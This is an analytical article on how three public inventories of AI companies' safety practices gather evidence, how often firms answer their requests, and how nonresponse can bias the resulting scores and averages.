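# Measuring AI developers' safety practices when firms choose whether to respond

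## What do inventories of AI safety practices record, and where does the information come from?

An inventory of AI safety practices is a public record, compiled by people outside the companies, of what each AI developer does or discloses about safety. Some inventories only describe the firms, and others also score them. They exist because developers hold most of the information about how they test and guard their systems and mostly decide for themselves how much to publish. Policymakers, journalists, customers and investors can use an inventory to compare firms whose own documents are scattered and follow no common format.

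*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 AI agents without scoring them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and agents run on. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, gives letter grades to nine leading AI companies. All three inventories use desk research, which means collecting evidence from public documents without the firm's help. Their teams also ask the firms for information, but many firms provide none.

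The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* defines an AI agent as an AI system that works with little human oversight, plans towards high-level goals, acts on the world through software tools, and copes with loosely worded instructions. In practice, the researchers required an agent to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls without help, and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

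### One entry, from the firm to the published cell

HubSpot sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. Its Breeze Agents resolve support tickets, research sales prospects and write outreach messages. One column of the AI Agent Index is headed "Third-party testing, audits, and red-teaming" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails). In the Breeze row, this column covers whether anyone outside HubSpot has tested the agents for safety.

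Staufer and colleagues report that a firm called PacketLabs put Breeze through a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system. The test is a practice, something a developer does, while disclosure is what the developer tells outsiders about it. A developer can run a thorough test and keep it private, or run a modest one and describe it in terms that suggest more.

In April 2026, HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a page in the company's online trust centre, listed three security frameworks under each agent but did not mention a penetration test. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's profile of the product, traces the test to a different HubSpot page about the company's general security programme, which lists it alongside ordinary compliance certificates. A researcher who read only the Breeze page would conclude that there was no penetration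 test to record.

Even people who know about the test disagree about what HubSpot has published, which should be easy to establish. Staufer and colleagues write that HubSpot gives no methodology and no results. Adversa AI does report results: low overall risk, and a weakness to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads, which can hijack it) that HubSpot had not fully fixed. Adversa cites HubSpot's model cards for the prompt-injection finding and also, oddly, the Index's own entry for Breeze. Adversa's profile gives two different values for its headline risk score, so it would be rash to trust its account over the academics'.

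Seven researchers did the annotation, each taking particular columns, so one person judged outside testing for all 30 agents. They read documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents in English and Mandarin, and ran no experiments on the agents. A test had to concern the agent itself, so they excluded general compliance audits and counted evaluations of the underlying model only if the developer tied them properly to the agent. A second annotator reviewed every cell, the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion, and a language model with web search then looked for errors, which a person checked. Thirty-seven discrepancies in 1,350 cells is a low number, but it shows only that two people read the same documents in the same way. They would still agree on a wrong entry if, for example, neither of them opened the right HubSpot page.

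The annotator also has to decide whether a given test counts as a test of the agent. Suppose PacketLabs tested the security of HubSpot's whole platform, including Breeze. An annotator could reasonably record this as a third-party test of the agent or exclude it from the column as a general audit, and the cell would look equally definite either way.

On 12 December 2025 the team emailed the companies a view-only copy of the draft and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026, a period that included Christmas and New Year. A company that does not reply is an example of unit nonresponse. A company that corrects its pricing and list of models but skips the question about outside testing is an example of item nonresponse. A company that does reply may engage in strategic self-reporting, which means choosing or wording answers for their effect on a score or a reputation. Any firm has good reason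 to point out a test that the researchers missed, but much less reason to volunteer that the testers found a vulnerability it has not fixed.

If a company doesn't respond to the AI Agent Index, its entry stays as the researchers drafted it, whereas an ordinary survey would show a visible gap. Only four of the 30 agents drew substantive comments, so most of the Index is the researchers' draft. An entry that a company checked in full looks much like one from a company that never opened the email. Entries may occasionally show what a company contributed. In the *Zapier Agents* entry, a statement about guardrails is tagged "company source", where other statements have a link and an archived copy, possibly because Zapier supplied the statement.

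Filled cells in the published version average only 14 words to cover who tested, what they tested and the result. Where the team found no public information, it wrote "None found", as in the AI Agent Index's entry on sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment) for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

Breeze was tested, HubSpot disclosed the test somewhere, and Staufer and colleagues describe it in their paper. Yet they do not list Breeze among the agents with documented third-party testing. They do not explain why, but the most likely reason is the rule about agent-specific tests. A test can therefore be disclosed and found but left out of the headline count, because of a reasonable definition that most readers of the headline will never see.

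### How the three teams collect their evidence

The Agent Index team began with 95 candidate products, which it found largely by querying AI research tools. Thirty met the criteria. Besides being an agent in the sense above, a product had to be public, usable without programming and general in purpose. It also needed at least one sign of importance: heavy search traffic or popularity among programmers, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer already prominent in safety commitments and similar lists. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise tools such as Breeze.

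Each row in the AI Agent Index represents a product rather than a company. The home page lists agents from 22 developers, including five from OpenAI and three from Google. Percentages of agents are therefore not percentages of firms, and a policy change at OpenAI could change a sixth of the rows at once.

The inventory records 45 fields for each agent. The published list reaches that total only if it includes the four fields that record why the agent qualified, such as its search volume. Other fields give the product's name, website and price. Eight cover safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents.

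Wan and colleagues ask each developer to write the first draft of its own transparency report. Their 100 indicators cover the resources used to build a model (34 indicators, on matters such as training data and computing power), the model itself (30, including risks and mitigations) and its use in the world (36). The team asked 23 companies for reports, scored those reports against the indicators, and then went back to the companies to clarify their practices and press for fuller disclosure. The final scores cover 13 companies. Seven of them wrote their own reports. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers gathered the information themselves, with AI tools to help find documents and a person to review each item.

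The ranking therefore combines scores based on two methods. A company that writes its own report can use it to disclose facts for the first time, and it knows exactly which facts earn points. If a company declines, its score depends on what the researchers can find. The method has also changed between editions. In 2023 the team compiled public information and let companies contest the scores. In 2024 it required reports from the companies. In 2025 it accepted reports where it could get them and rewrote many of the indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret the latest fall as a real decline in transparency, and every company whose change from 2024 to 2025 they list did lose points. Some of that loss may come from the new indicators, but it is impossible to tell how much from the averages alone.

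The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its staff review company documents, news reports, other organisations' assessments and the results of outside safety benchmarks. They also send companies a 35-question survey, mainly on subjects about which companies publish little, such as protection for whistleblowers and the terms on which outsiders test models before release. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute emailed the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Five of the nine companies returned it. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond loses the chance to add evidence and also looks worse on information sharing.

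Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company from A+ to F in the domains they know. They apply no fixed weights, so in grading risk assessment, one reviewer may care mostly about outside testing and another about how hard the company tried to draw out dangerous behaviour in its own tests. The institute averages the grades within each domain and then across domains. In the 2026 edition, overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Reviewers can account for problems that a fixed rubric would miss, and they do complain about impressive policies that no one has the authority to enforce. However, readers can't trace a D back to the facts behind it without the grading sheets, and even those don't show how each reviewer weighted the facts.

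### Three shares that readers confuse

The share of firms that have a safety practice, such as outside testing, can differ from the share that disclose having it, and from the share for which researchers found a disclosure. People quote the last figure as though it were the share of firms that have the practice.

If every disclosure is true and the researchers credit nothing by mistake, the three are linked by simple multiplication:

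F = P × d × s

Here P is the share of firms with the practice, d is the fraction of those firms that disclose it, and s is the fraction of those disclosures that the researchers find and accept. F is the share found, which appears in the inventory. Suppose 12 of 30 agents have had an outside test, the developers of six of them say so publicly, and the researchers find three of those statements. The inventory then shows three tested agents out of 30. It would show the same number if only three agents had been tested, their developers all said so, and the researchers found every statement. Readers of the published table couldn't tell these two industries apart, although the second tests a quarter as many agents as the first and is far more open about it.

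The formula doesn't hold when there are errors in the other direction, because F can then be too high to treat safely as a minimum. For example, a firm may claim a test that was trivial or never happened, or a researcher may credit an agent with a test of its underlying model.

The three teams look for different things under the name of outside testing, and a positive entry means something different in each case.

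| Inventory team | What the team looks for | What a positive entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | The scope of external tests of the agent itself, and who ran them | The researchers found a public statement that fits their definition |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether the developer discloses who evaluated the model before release, and whom it contracted to evaluate risks | The developer disclosed enough to earn the point |
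| Future of Life Institute | Whether independent experts had meaningful access before release, and what ties they have to the company | Reviewers had evidence, public or from the survey, to weigh in a domain grade |

The Agent Index estimates the share of developers for which its search found a given safety practice. The more thorough the search, the closer this estimate is to the share that disclose the practice, but the Index cannot directly measure the share that have it. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public information may miss internal evaluations and risk management.

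The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best of the three at measuring disclosure, which is what Wan and colleagues set out to measure. Seven companies wrote reports disclosing their information, so almost everything they disclosed was found. For the six that did not, the score again reflects only the disclosures that were found. A few indicators measure practice directly. For example, anyone can check whether a developer has released its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by trying to download them. Most of the 100 indicators don't measure practice directly, and a developer that tests exhaustively in private gets no points for it.

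The AI Safety Index is meant to measure companies' practices, but it does so only in part. Its benchmark results measure how a company's model behaves without relying on the company's word. Its survey covers some practices that companies had never described publicly, and the answers become disclosures too because the Future of Life Institute publishes them in full. Nearly everything else rests on company documents. The institute says that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor implementation. The index's final grades are not proportions, so they cannot be used as any of the three quantities, though a reader could count disclosures indicator by indicator from the grading sheets.

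### The Agent Index's headline findings

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 cells in their table, or 17%. This overall rate understates how much safety information is missing, because the table also includes easily found items such as names and websites. In the eight safety columns, they found no information for 135 of 240 cells, or 56%, compared with about 8% in the rest of the table. Enterprise agents had the most missing safety information (66% of cells), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). The safety total may include some cells where there was nothing to find, since an empty cell in the column for known incidents may just mean that nothing has gone wrong.

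Four of the 30 agents have their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system's evaluations and risks. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though elsewhere the same paper gives the number as only two. Half of the agents refer to a published AI safety framework, and ten have no framework documentation that the team could find. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the agents.

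Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and documented testing for three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers do not say how they classified the other four. One must be Claude Code, the only agent for which they found something in all eight safety columns. Its entry for outside testing lists a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, reported in the system card for Opus 4.5, the model that Claude Code runs on. Perhaps the team recorded the benchmark but did not count it because it tested the model rather than the agent. Breeze, which had a penetration test, may be another of the four.

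The figure of 23 has since appeared in three versions. In the paper, 23 agents have no third-party testing information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that 23 agents provide no data from third-party testing, which could be true even of a firm that announced a test but withheld the results. The AI Agent Index home page says that 23 of the 30 "have no third-party testing". Only this last version describes what the firms do, and the researchers collected no evidence that could support it. If Breeze is among the 23, the home page is wrong about at least one agent by the paper's own account, unless PacketLabs's work was the kind of general audit that the column leaves out.

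## Which firms respond, which refuse, and why?

Response rates fell in the latest editions of the AI Agent Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The number of firms responding to the AI Safety Index rose from three to five and has stayed at five.

| Inventory and edition | Whom the team asked | How many answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, 2024 | Developers of 67 systems | Not stated | 36% |
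| AI Agent Index, 2025 | Developers of 30 agents | Not stated | 23% |
| Transparency Index, 2024 | 19 firms | 14 | 74% |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 23 firms | 7 | 30% |
| Safety Index, July 2025 | 7 firms | 3 | 43% |
| Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 firms | 5 | 63% |
| Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 firms | 5 | 56% |

These shares measure different things. In the Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues count any reply towards their 23%, but they got substantive comments for only four of 30 agents, or 13%. The 23% could be a share of agents or of developers, since seven of 30 agents and five of 22 developers both round to it. The Transparency Index counted a firm as taking part only if it wrote a report on 100 indicators, so its 30% represents much more work by companies than the Agent Index's 23%.

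Wan and colleagues say that ten of the 23 companies they contacted for the Transparency Index neither took part nor received a score. Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer now called Z.ai) and Stability AI never replied, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. The paper lists only these nine names, so an eighth firm may also have declined. Six other companies wrote no report but received scores anyway, and the paper doesn't say which of them refused and which ignored the request. It therefore shows whether a firm refused or didn't reply for nine of the 16 that wrote no report.

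The team approached more firms in 2025 than in 2024, including Chinese companies it had never scored, but this can explain only a small part of the drop in the response rate. All seven firms that wrote reports in 2025 had also written one in 2024, so if the team had asked only the 19 firms from the year before, the rate would have been at most 37% (7 of 19), half the 2024 rate. Some 2024 participants may have dropped out because the 2025 edition excludes developers that released no model that year. That rule doesn't account for Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that both wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to write them in 2025.

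The Safety Index began in December 2024 with six firms: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (Hardin, 2024, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures*). The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) includes an appendix of company responses. xAI was probably among the respondents, since the institute later wrote that xAI's failure to answer in 2026 was its first "since the first edition". The institute reports that OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI returned the survey in July 2025, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. It also reports that by December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined these three, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not responded. In the July 2026 edition, it lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai as respondents, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral as non-respondents.

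The institute presents this as progress. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Three of the five had already answered in July, so this is true only if it means that the total had never reached five before. After the 2026 edition, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, pointed out in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that more than half the companies now take part, whereas there was almost no interest at first, and said, "It shows that they care."

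Participation has grown since mid-2025, but all of that growth came in one edition. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the number of respondents stayed the same and the share fell, because Mistral joined the list of firms and did not respond. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that four of the five American companies responded, all except Meta. Seven months later, four of the five still responded, but Meta was now among them and xAI was not.

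### The same firm answers one team and ignores another

Nine companies have received requests from both the Transparency Index team and the Future of Life Institute. In the table below, "yes" means the firm wrote its own transparency report or returned the safety survey, and a dash means the firm was not part of that edition. The table can't include the Agent Index because Staufer and colleagues kept their correspondence with companies confidential and do not name the ones that replied.

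| Firm | Transparency 2024 | Transparency 2025 | Safety, July 2025 | Safety, Dec. 2025 | Safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | – | No |
| xAI | – | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
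| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | – | No | – | No | No |

OpenAI has responded in every edition, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have never responded. The other six developers have responded in some editions but not others, so a single edition is not enough to classify a developer as open or secretive.

The spring of 2025 offers the cleanest comparison because two teams collected answers from firms in the same few months. Wan and colleagues approached companies in late April and received transparency reports in May and June. The Future of Life Institute, which sent firms a safety survey, gathered its evidence between 24 March and 24 June. Seven firms received both requests. OpenAI answered both. Google and Meta wrote transparency reports but didn't return the survey, xAI and Zhipu AI did the reverse, and Anthropic and DeepSeek did neither. If each team's three respondents had been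 chosen at random from the seven, the expected overlap would have been 3 × 3 ÷ 7, or about 1.3 firms, close to the actual overlap of one. Seven companies are too few to prove that the two decisions are unrelated, but there is no sign here that firms that answered one request were more likely to answer the other.

Anthropic turned down both the Safety Index and the Transparency Index in the spring of 2025. It returned its first safety survey in October, months after the deadline for transparency reports had passed. The company may favour the Safety Index, as the table seems to suggest, or it may have changed its policy on outside questionnaires over the summer. Its response to the next Transparency Index would be better evidence of which explanation is right than anything in the table.

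A firm's nationality is also a weak predictor of whether it responds. The institute warned in July 2025 that publishing safety information and voluntary self-governance are less established norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that regulation in China already covers some of the same matters. That could well explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't respond, but Z.ai, which is also Chinese, has returned the last three safety surveys. OpenAI is the only other firm to have done so.

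### Did academics inflate the 2024 rate?

Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall in the Agent Index's response rate, from 36% to 23%, to a change in which agents it covered. The 2024 edition used broader criteria and included a number of agents built by university research groups, which responded at a high rate. The 2025 edition covers company products. If academics reply more readily than companies, dropping the academics lowers the overall rate even if companies reply as often as before.

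The first edition of the AI Agent Index gives enough numbers to test whether this could work. It covers 67 systems, of which 18 came from academic groups and 49 from companies. A response rate of 36% implies about 24 replies. Suppose that companies replied at the same 23% rate in both years:

Replies in total: 0.36 × 67 = 24.1

Replies from companies: 0.23 × 49 = 11.3

Replies left over for academics: 24.1 − 11.3 = 12.8

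Academic response rate needed: 12.8 ÷ 18 = 71%

So about 71% of the academic groups would have had to answer. That is high but believable, because these groups mostly want others to use and cite their work, and they had released the code for 16 of the 18 academic systems. The explanation could therefore account for the whole fall.

It could also account for more than the whole fall, or for none of it. Neither edition reports academic and company replies separately, so the company rate in 2024 could lie anywhere in a wide range.

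| Academic replies (of 18) | Company replies (of 49) | Company response rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 49% |
| 9 | 15 | 31% |
| 13 | 11 | 22% |
| 16 | 8 | 16% |
| 18 | 6 | 12% |

Staufer and colleagues say the academics replied at a high rate. If so, the top row can be ruled out, but the other rows remain possible. If half of the 18 academics answered, companies have become less responsive since 2024. If 16 answered, companies have become more responsive, even though the overall response rate fell.

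The calculation assumes that each system has a different developer, but in the 2024 edition Google DeepMind has three systems, and OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley and the National University of Singapore have two each. Counting each organisation once leaves 61 developers, 15 of them academic. The required academic rate then rises to about 76%, and the possible company rate ranges from 15% to 48%. This correction makes little difference, and it probably goes too far, since two laboratories at Stanford may be unrelated.

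The academics were one of several things that changed between the editions. In 2024 the team contacted developers over a period of months, writing to each one as soon as its 33-field draft was finished. In 2025 it wrote to them all at once, shortly before Christmas, with 45-field drafts. The companies also differed, because the 2025 criteria favour large and prominent developers, whose staff presumably receive more such requests. The team has the correspondence from both years, so it could settle the matter by publishing two numbers.

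### What counts as a normal response rate

AI developers' response rates are within or above the normal range for business research. *Survey Response Rate Levels and Trends in Organizational Research* (Baruch and Holtom, 2008) covers 490 survey-based studies published in 2000 and 2005. The average response rate was 52.7% for surveys of individuals and 35.7% for surveys that asked organisations for information, usually through a senior manager. The standard deviation for the organisational surveys was 18.8 points. Compared with those surveys, 23% and 30% are low but ordinary, 56% is good, and the Transparency Index's 74% in 2024 is exceptional.

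The benchmark is two decades old and covers only studies that journals accepted, which probably leaves out many with very poor response rates. Business surveys also tend to promise anonymity, whereas the Future of Life Institute publishes each company's answers under its name.

### Authority, capacity and motive

Tomaskovic-Devey, Leiter and Thompson (1994), in *Organizational Survey Nonresponse*, argue that an organisation answers a survey only if someone who receives it has the authority to speak for the organisation, and the organisation has both the capacity to put the answer together and a motive to respond. Wan and colleagues report three of the reasons companies gave for declining, without naming the companies. One company does not regard itself as an AI developer, another thinks this kind of transparency is inappropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, and a third said its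 team was too busy.

The busy team clearly lacked capacity, and the 2025 request took a lot of work. Companies had four weeks to write their reports, or up to six on request, and they needed that time to collect information from different internal teams and decide what they could release. Firms that had written a report in 2024 couldn't just update it, because only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged and 55 were new. In 2024, by contrast, the researchers had reused the indicators on which they scored ten companies in 2023.

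Still, a firm may also say it is too busy as a polite way to refuse. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined despite being among the richest companies in the world, while the start-ups AI21 Labs and Writer responded. These firms differ in their motive to respond, because a good transparency score is worth more to some than to others.

The company that cited its business customers as a reason to refuse is harder to believe, at least as a general rule. Wan and colleagues classify four of the firms they scored as enterprise-focused: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon. All four wrote their own reports, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. If anything, selling to businesses seems to give a firm a reason to take part, perhaps because corporate buyers ask for much of the same information before they sign a contract. The company that refused may have had a particular concern about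 its own customers, but its competitors evidently did not share it.

A firm that doesn't see itself as an AI developer is making a different claim, that the researchers should not have asked it. If survey researchers agreed, they would call the firm ineligible and remove it from the calculation. Removing one such firm would raise the Transparency Index's response rate from 7 of 23 (30%) to 7 of 22 (32%). A company that thinks of itself as a maker of design software or telephones may also have nobody whose job includes answering questions about its AI models.

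Whether someone at the firm has the authority to respond is the hardest condition to observe from outside, though the surveys' questions suggest that it matters. The Future of Life Institute's survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing policy, six on external testing before release, three on the company's internal use of its models and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. In most companies no single employee could answer all of these, and anyone who filled in the survey would want approval from someone senior.

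A survey request that has to pass between two teams can easily get stuck, and this may have happened at Google. In the spring of 2025, Google wrote a transparency report, while its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, left the safety survey unanswered. In the same edition, the institute advised Google DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. Nobody on either team has said publicly that the request got stuck.

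A company's motive for responding explains the most, and it differs between inventories. Staufer and colleagues asked for the least effort, since companies only had to check a draft already written for them, yet they got the lowest response rate. The most likely reason is that the Agent Index awards no scores, so a company loses very little by ignoring the email. Its first edition omitted scorecards partly because developers could game them with perfunctory disclosures. The other two inventories rank firms by name, and the Safety Index even counts returning the survey as one of its indicators.

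In December 2025 the institute publicly advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the next survey. Only Meta did, although the other two had the same score to gain, so public pressure seems to work on some firms and not on others. Among the companies that Wan and colleagues scored, the five large ones that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that such firms want to avoid a bad score but see little reward for an excellent one.

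Whether a firm responds probably also depends on who is asking. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Z.ai's chief executive signed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Z.ai returns the institute's surveys but has never replied to Wan and colleagues. Sympathy with the institute would explain both the signature and the difference in Z.ai's responses.

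Mistral told Axios that the Safety Index penalises developers that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Mistral was objecting to the grades and did not give this as its reason for ignoring the survey. It would be a weak reason, because Mistral also stopped writing transparency reports for an index in which developers of openly released models outscore the rest on average.

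### Refusing and forgetting

Rogelberg and Stanton (2007), in *Understanding and Dealing With Organizational Survey Nonresponse*, separate active nonrespondents, who decide not to take part, from passive ones, who never received the survey, forgot about it or ran out of time. In employee surveys, which are their main focus, passive nonrespondents tend to resemble respondents, while active ones are more likely to differ from them, for instance by being unhappier with the organisation. If the same holds for companies, firms that forget to reply bias an inventory of safety practices less than firms that refuse.

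The seven companies that declined to write transparency reports are active nonrespondents by definition, even the one that may have been short of time. Silence is harder to classify. For the Agent Index, much of the silence was probably passive, because the inventory was unscored, the draft looked finished and the deadline fell just after the holidays. Zhipu AI's silence towards Wan and colleagues is ambiguous, since the company was answering a different English-language survey the same spring. The request may have reached the wrong person, or someone may have read it and decided that one questionnaire was enough.

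xAI's lapse in 2026 looks more like a decision. The company had returned the survey in both 2025 editions, so somebody there knew what it was, and the institute had kept most of the questions the same, so xAI could have reused many of its old answers. Lost capacity is the main alternative. The institute's 2026 report finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a company without such a team might have nobody to fill in the form. But that finding is partly circular, because the survey includes questions about safety teams, and xAI's answers would have been evidence. xAI has not explained itself in any of the institute's reports.

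### Lawyers and confidentiality

None of the three published reasons for declining mentions legal risk, but lawyers may still have played a part, since companies rarely announce that they are keeping quiet on legal advice. The Transparency Index includes a request for developers to name their five largest sources of several kinds of training data, and copyright holders are suing over the use of such data. Anthropic settled one of these cases for $1.5 billion in 2025, the same year it stopped writing transparency reports. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic has given no public reason that would connect the two.

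Lawsuits evidently don't always stop a company from responding. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and both companies returned the 2026 safety survey. A legal department worried about liability can also let the company take part but remove the risky answers. OpenAI wrote a transparency report in 2025 but earned at most three of the 34 points on indicators covering the resources behind its model, such as training data. Anthropic and xAI, which wrote no report, also earned at most three each.

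Confidentiality agreements with suppliers are a weaker excuse than they may appear, because Wan and colleagues generally award the point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. Confidentiality on the researchers' side doesn't seem to bring many replies either. Staufer and colleagues kept their correspondence confidential and heard from 23% of companies, while the Future of Life Institute publishes every answer in full and heard from 56%. The two teams approached different companies with different things at stake, so this doesn't prove that publicity helps.

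## How far can missing firms distort the overall picture?

An average based on the firms that responded is wrong only if the other firms differ from them on average. Usually nobody can check this, because the other firms gave no answers. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is an exception, because the researchers scored six firms that wrote no report as well as the seven that did. Readers can therefore calculate how far the average for those seven is from the average for all 13.

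| Who wrote the report | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.14 |
| The researchers | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.00 |
| All 13 firms | | 40.69 |

If the Index's team had published only the reports that firms wrote themselves, the average score would have been 54 instead of 41, about 13 points too high. The scores come from Wan and colleagues and from the Index's website, which Stanford CRFM runs. One paragraph of the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.

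### Two formulas for nonresponse bias

The average for all firms combines the averages of the two groups, each weighted by its share of the firms:

ȳ = r × ȳ_R + (1 − r) × ȳ_N

Here r is the share of firms that responded, ȳ_R is the respondents' average and ȳ_N is the nonrespondents' average. Nonresponse bias is the gap between a figure computed from respondents and the true figure for all firms. Subtracting ȳ from ȳ_R gives:

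Bias = (1 − r) × (ȳ_R − ȳ_N)

The bias is the share of firms that are missing multiplied by the difference between the average scores of respondents and nonrespondents. For the Transparency Index, that is 6/13 × (54.14 − 25.00) = 13.45 points. The bias is small if few firms are missing or if the missing firms' average score is close to that of the respondents.

This formula treats every firm as either a respondent or a nonrespondent. In spring 2025, however, several firms answered one team and ignored another, so it is often more realistic to give each firm a response propensity, p, meaning the probability that it answers a given request. Firms with a high propensity then count for more in the respondents' average, which comes out at roughly the average of p × y divided by the average of p. By the definition of covariance, the average of p × y equals p̄ × ȳ + Cov(p, y). Dividing by p̄ and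 subtracting ȳ leaves:

Bias ≈ Cov(p, y) ÷ p̄

The covariance is positive if higher-scoring firms are more likely to respond, and zero if scores and propensities are unrelated. Setting each firm's propensity to 1 if it responded in 2025 and 0 if it did not gives a covariance of 7.24 and a mean propensity of 0.538. Dividing the covariance by the mean propensity again gives 13.45 points.

### Why a low response rate does not prove bias

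If 30% of firms respond for reasons unrelated to their scores, the covariance is zero and so is the expected bias. But when responding and scoring are correlated, a lower response rate increases the bias. Brick and Tourangeau (2018) show in their slides *Responsive Designs to Reduce Nonresponse Bias* that the same correlation produces four times as much bias at a response rate of 20% as at 80%. By the same arithmetic, the fall in the Transparency Index's response rate from 74% to 30% would multiply the bias by about 2.5.

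Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva (2008) conducted a meta-analysis to test how closely bias follows the response rate, pooling 959 estimates of nonresponse bias from 59 earlier studies. They found little or no relationship between a study's response rate and the size of its bias, while the bias varied greatly from one question to another within the same study. A review by the US National Academies draws the lesson that researchers can't count on removing bias just by working harder to raise the response rate.

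Higher response rates do tend to go with less bias, although this result is often taken to mean that response rates don't matter. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the same data and found important differences in bias between studies as well as within them. Their slides give a correlation of −0.19 between response rate and bias across individual estimates. Across study averages, it ranges from −0.26 to −0.41, depending on how they weight the studies. Even the strongest of these correlations leaves more than 80% of the variation in bias between studies unexplained.

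The bias was large in one example from the slides. Records on 2,689 people showed that 43.7% had voted, but the figure was 57.0% among the 904 who answered a survey. A sense of civic duty makes people more likely both to vote and to answer surveys. The Transparency Index has a similar problem, because more open companies are more likely to write a transparency report. Groves has suggested that surveys of the public often avoid serious bias because people have many unrelated reasons for taking part. A survey of 23 companies about their own openness is much less likely to avoid it.

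The bias also varies between questions in the Transparency Index, as Groves and Peytcheva's work suggests, even when the response rate is the same. Of the seven firms that wrote reports, three (43%) had openly released the weights of their main model, compared with five of all 13 (38%), so the seven would have been a good guide to the rest on that question. But four of the seven (57%) named the outside parties they pay to evaluate risks, compared with five of all 13 (38%), so the seven alone would have overstated this safety disclosure by 19 points.

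### Three ways for a firm to go missing

Data are missing completely at random if a firm's chance of being missing does not depend on its characteristics or score. If the team's email to Zhipu AI, which never replied, had gone to a spam folder by accident, the firm's absence would make the average less precise but would not bias it.

Accidents of this kind are unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups in the table. Of the 1,716 ways to choose six firms from the 13, only 14 give a combined score as low as that of the actual six. If chance alone had decided which firms wrote reports, a gap this large would have appeared less than 1% of the time. This comparison takes the scores at face value, although the researchers collected the evidence differently for the two groups.

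Data are "missing at random" when the chance that a firm's data are missing depends only on things researchers know about the firm. Despite the name, the pattern can be far from random. Midjourney, for example, sells image generation mainly to consumers, who rarely ask where training data came from. Suppose it wrote no report for that reason, and would have made the same choice whatever its score. Researchers could then estimate its score from those of similar firms that did respond.

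Business focus accounts for much of the Transparency Index gap between firms that wrote reports and firms that did not. The four enterprise-focused firms all wrote reports and averaged 68. Among the other nine firms, the three that wrote reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged 36, and the six that did not averaged 25. Excluding the enterprise-focused firms shrinks the gap from 29 points to 11. Because only three of the remaining firms wrote reports, some other difference between the firms could easily explain the 11 points.

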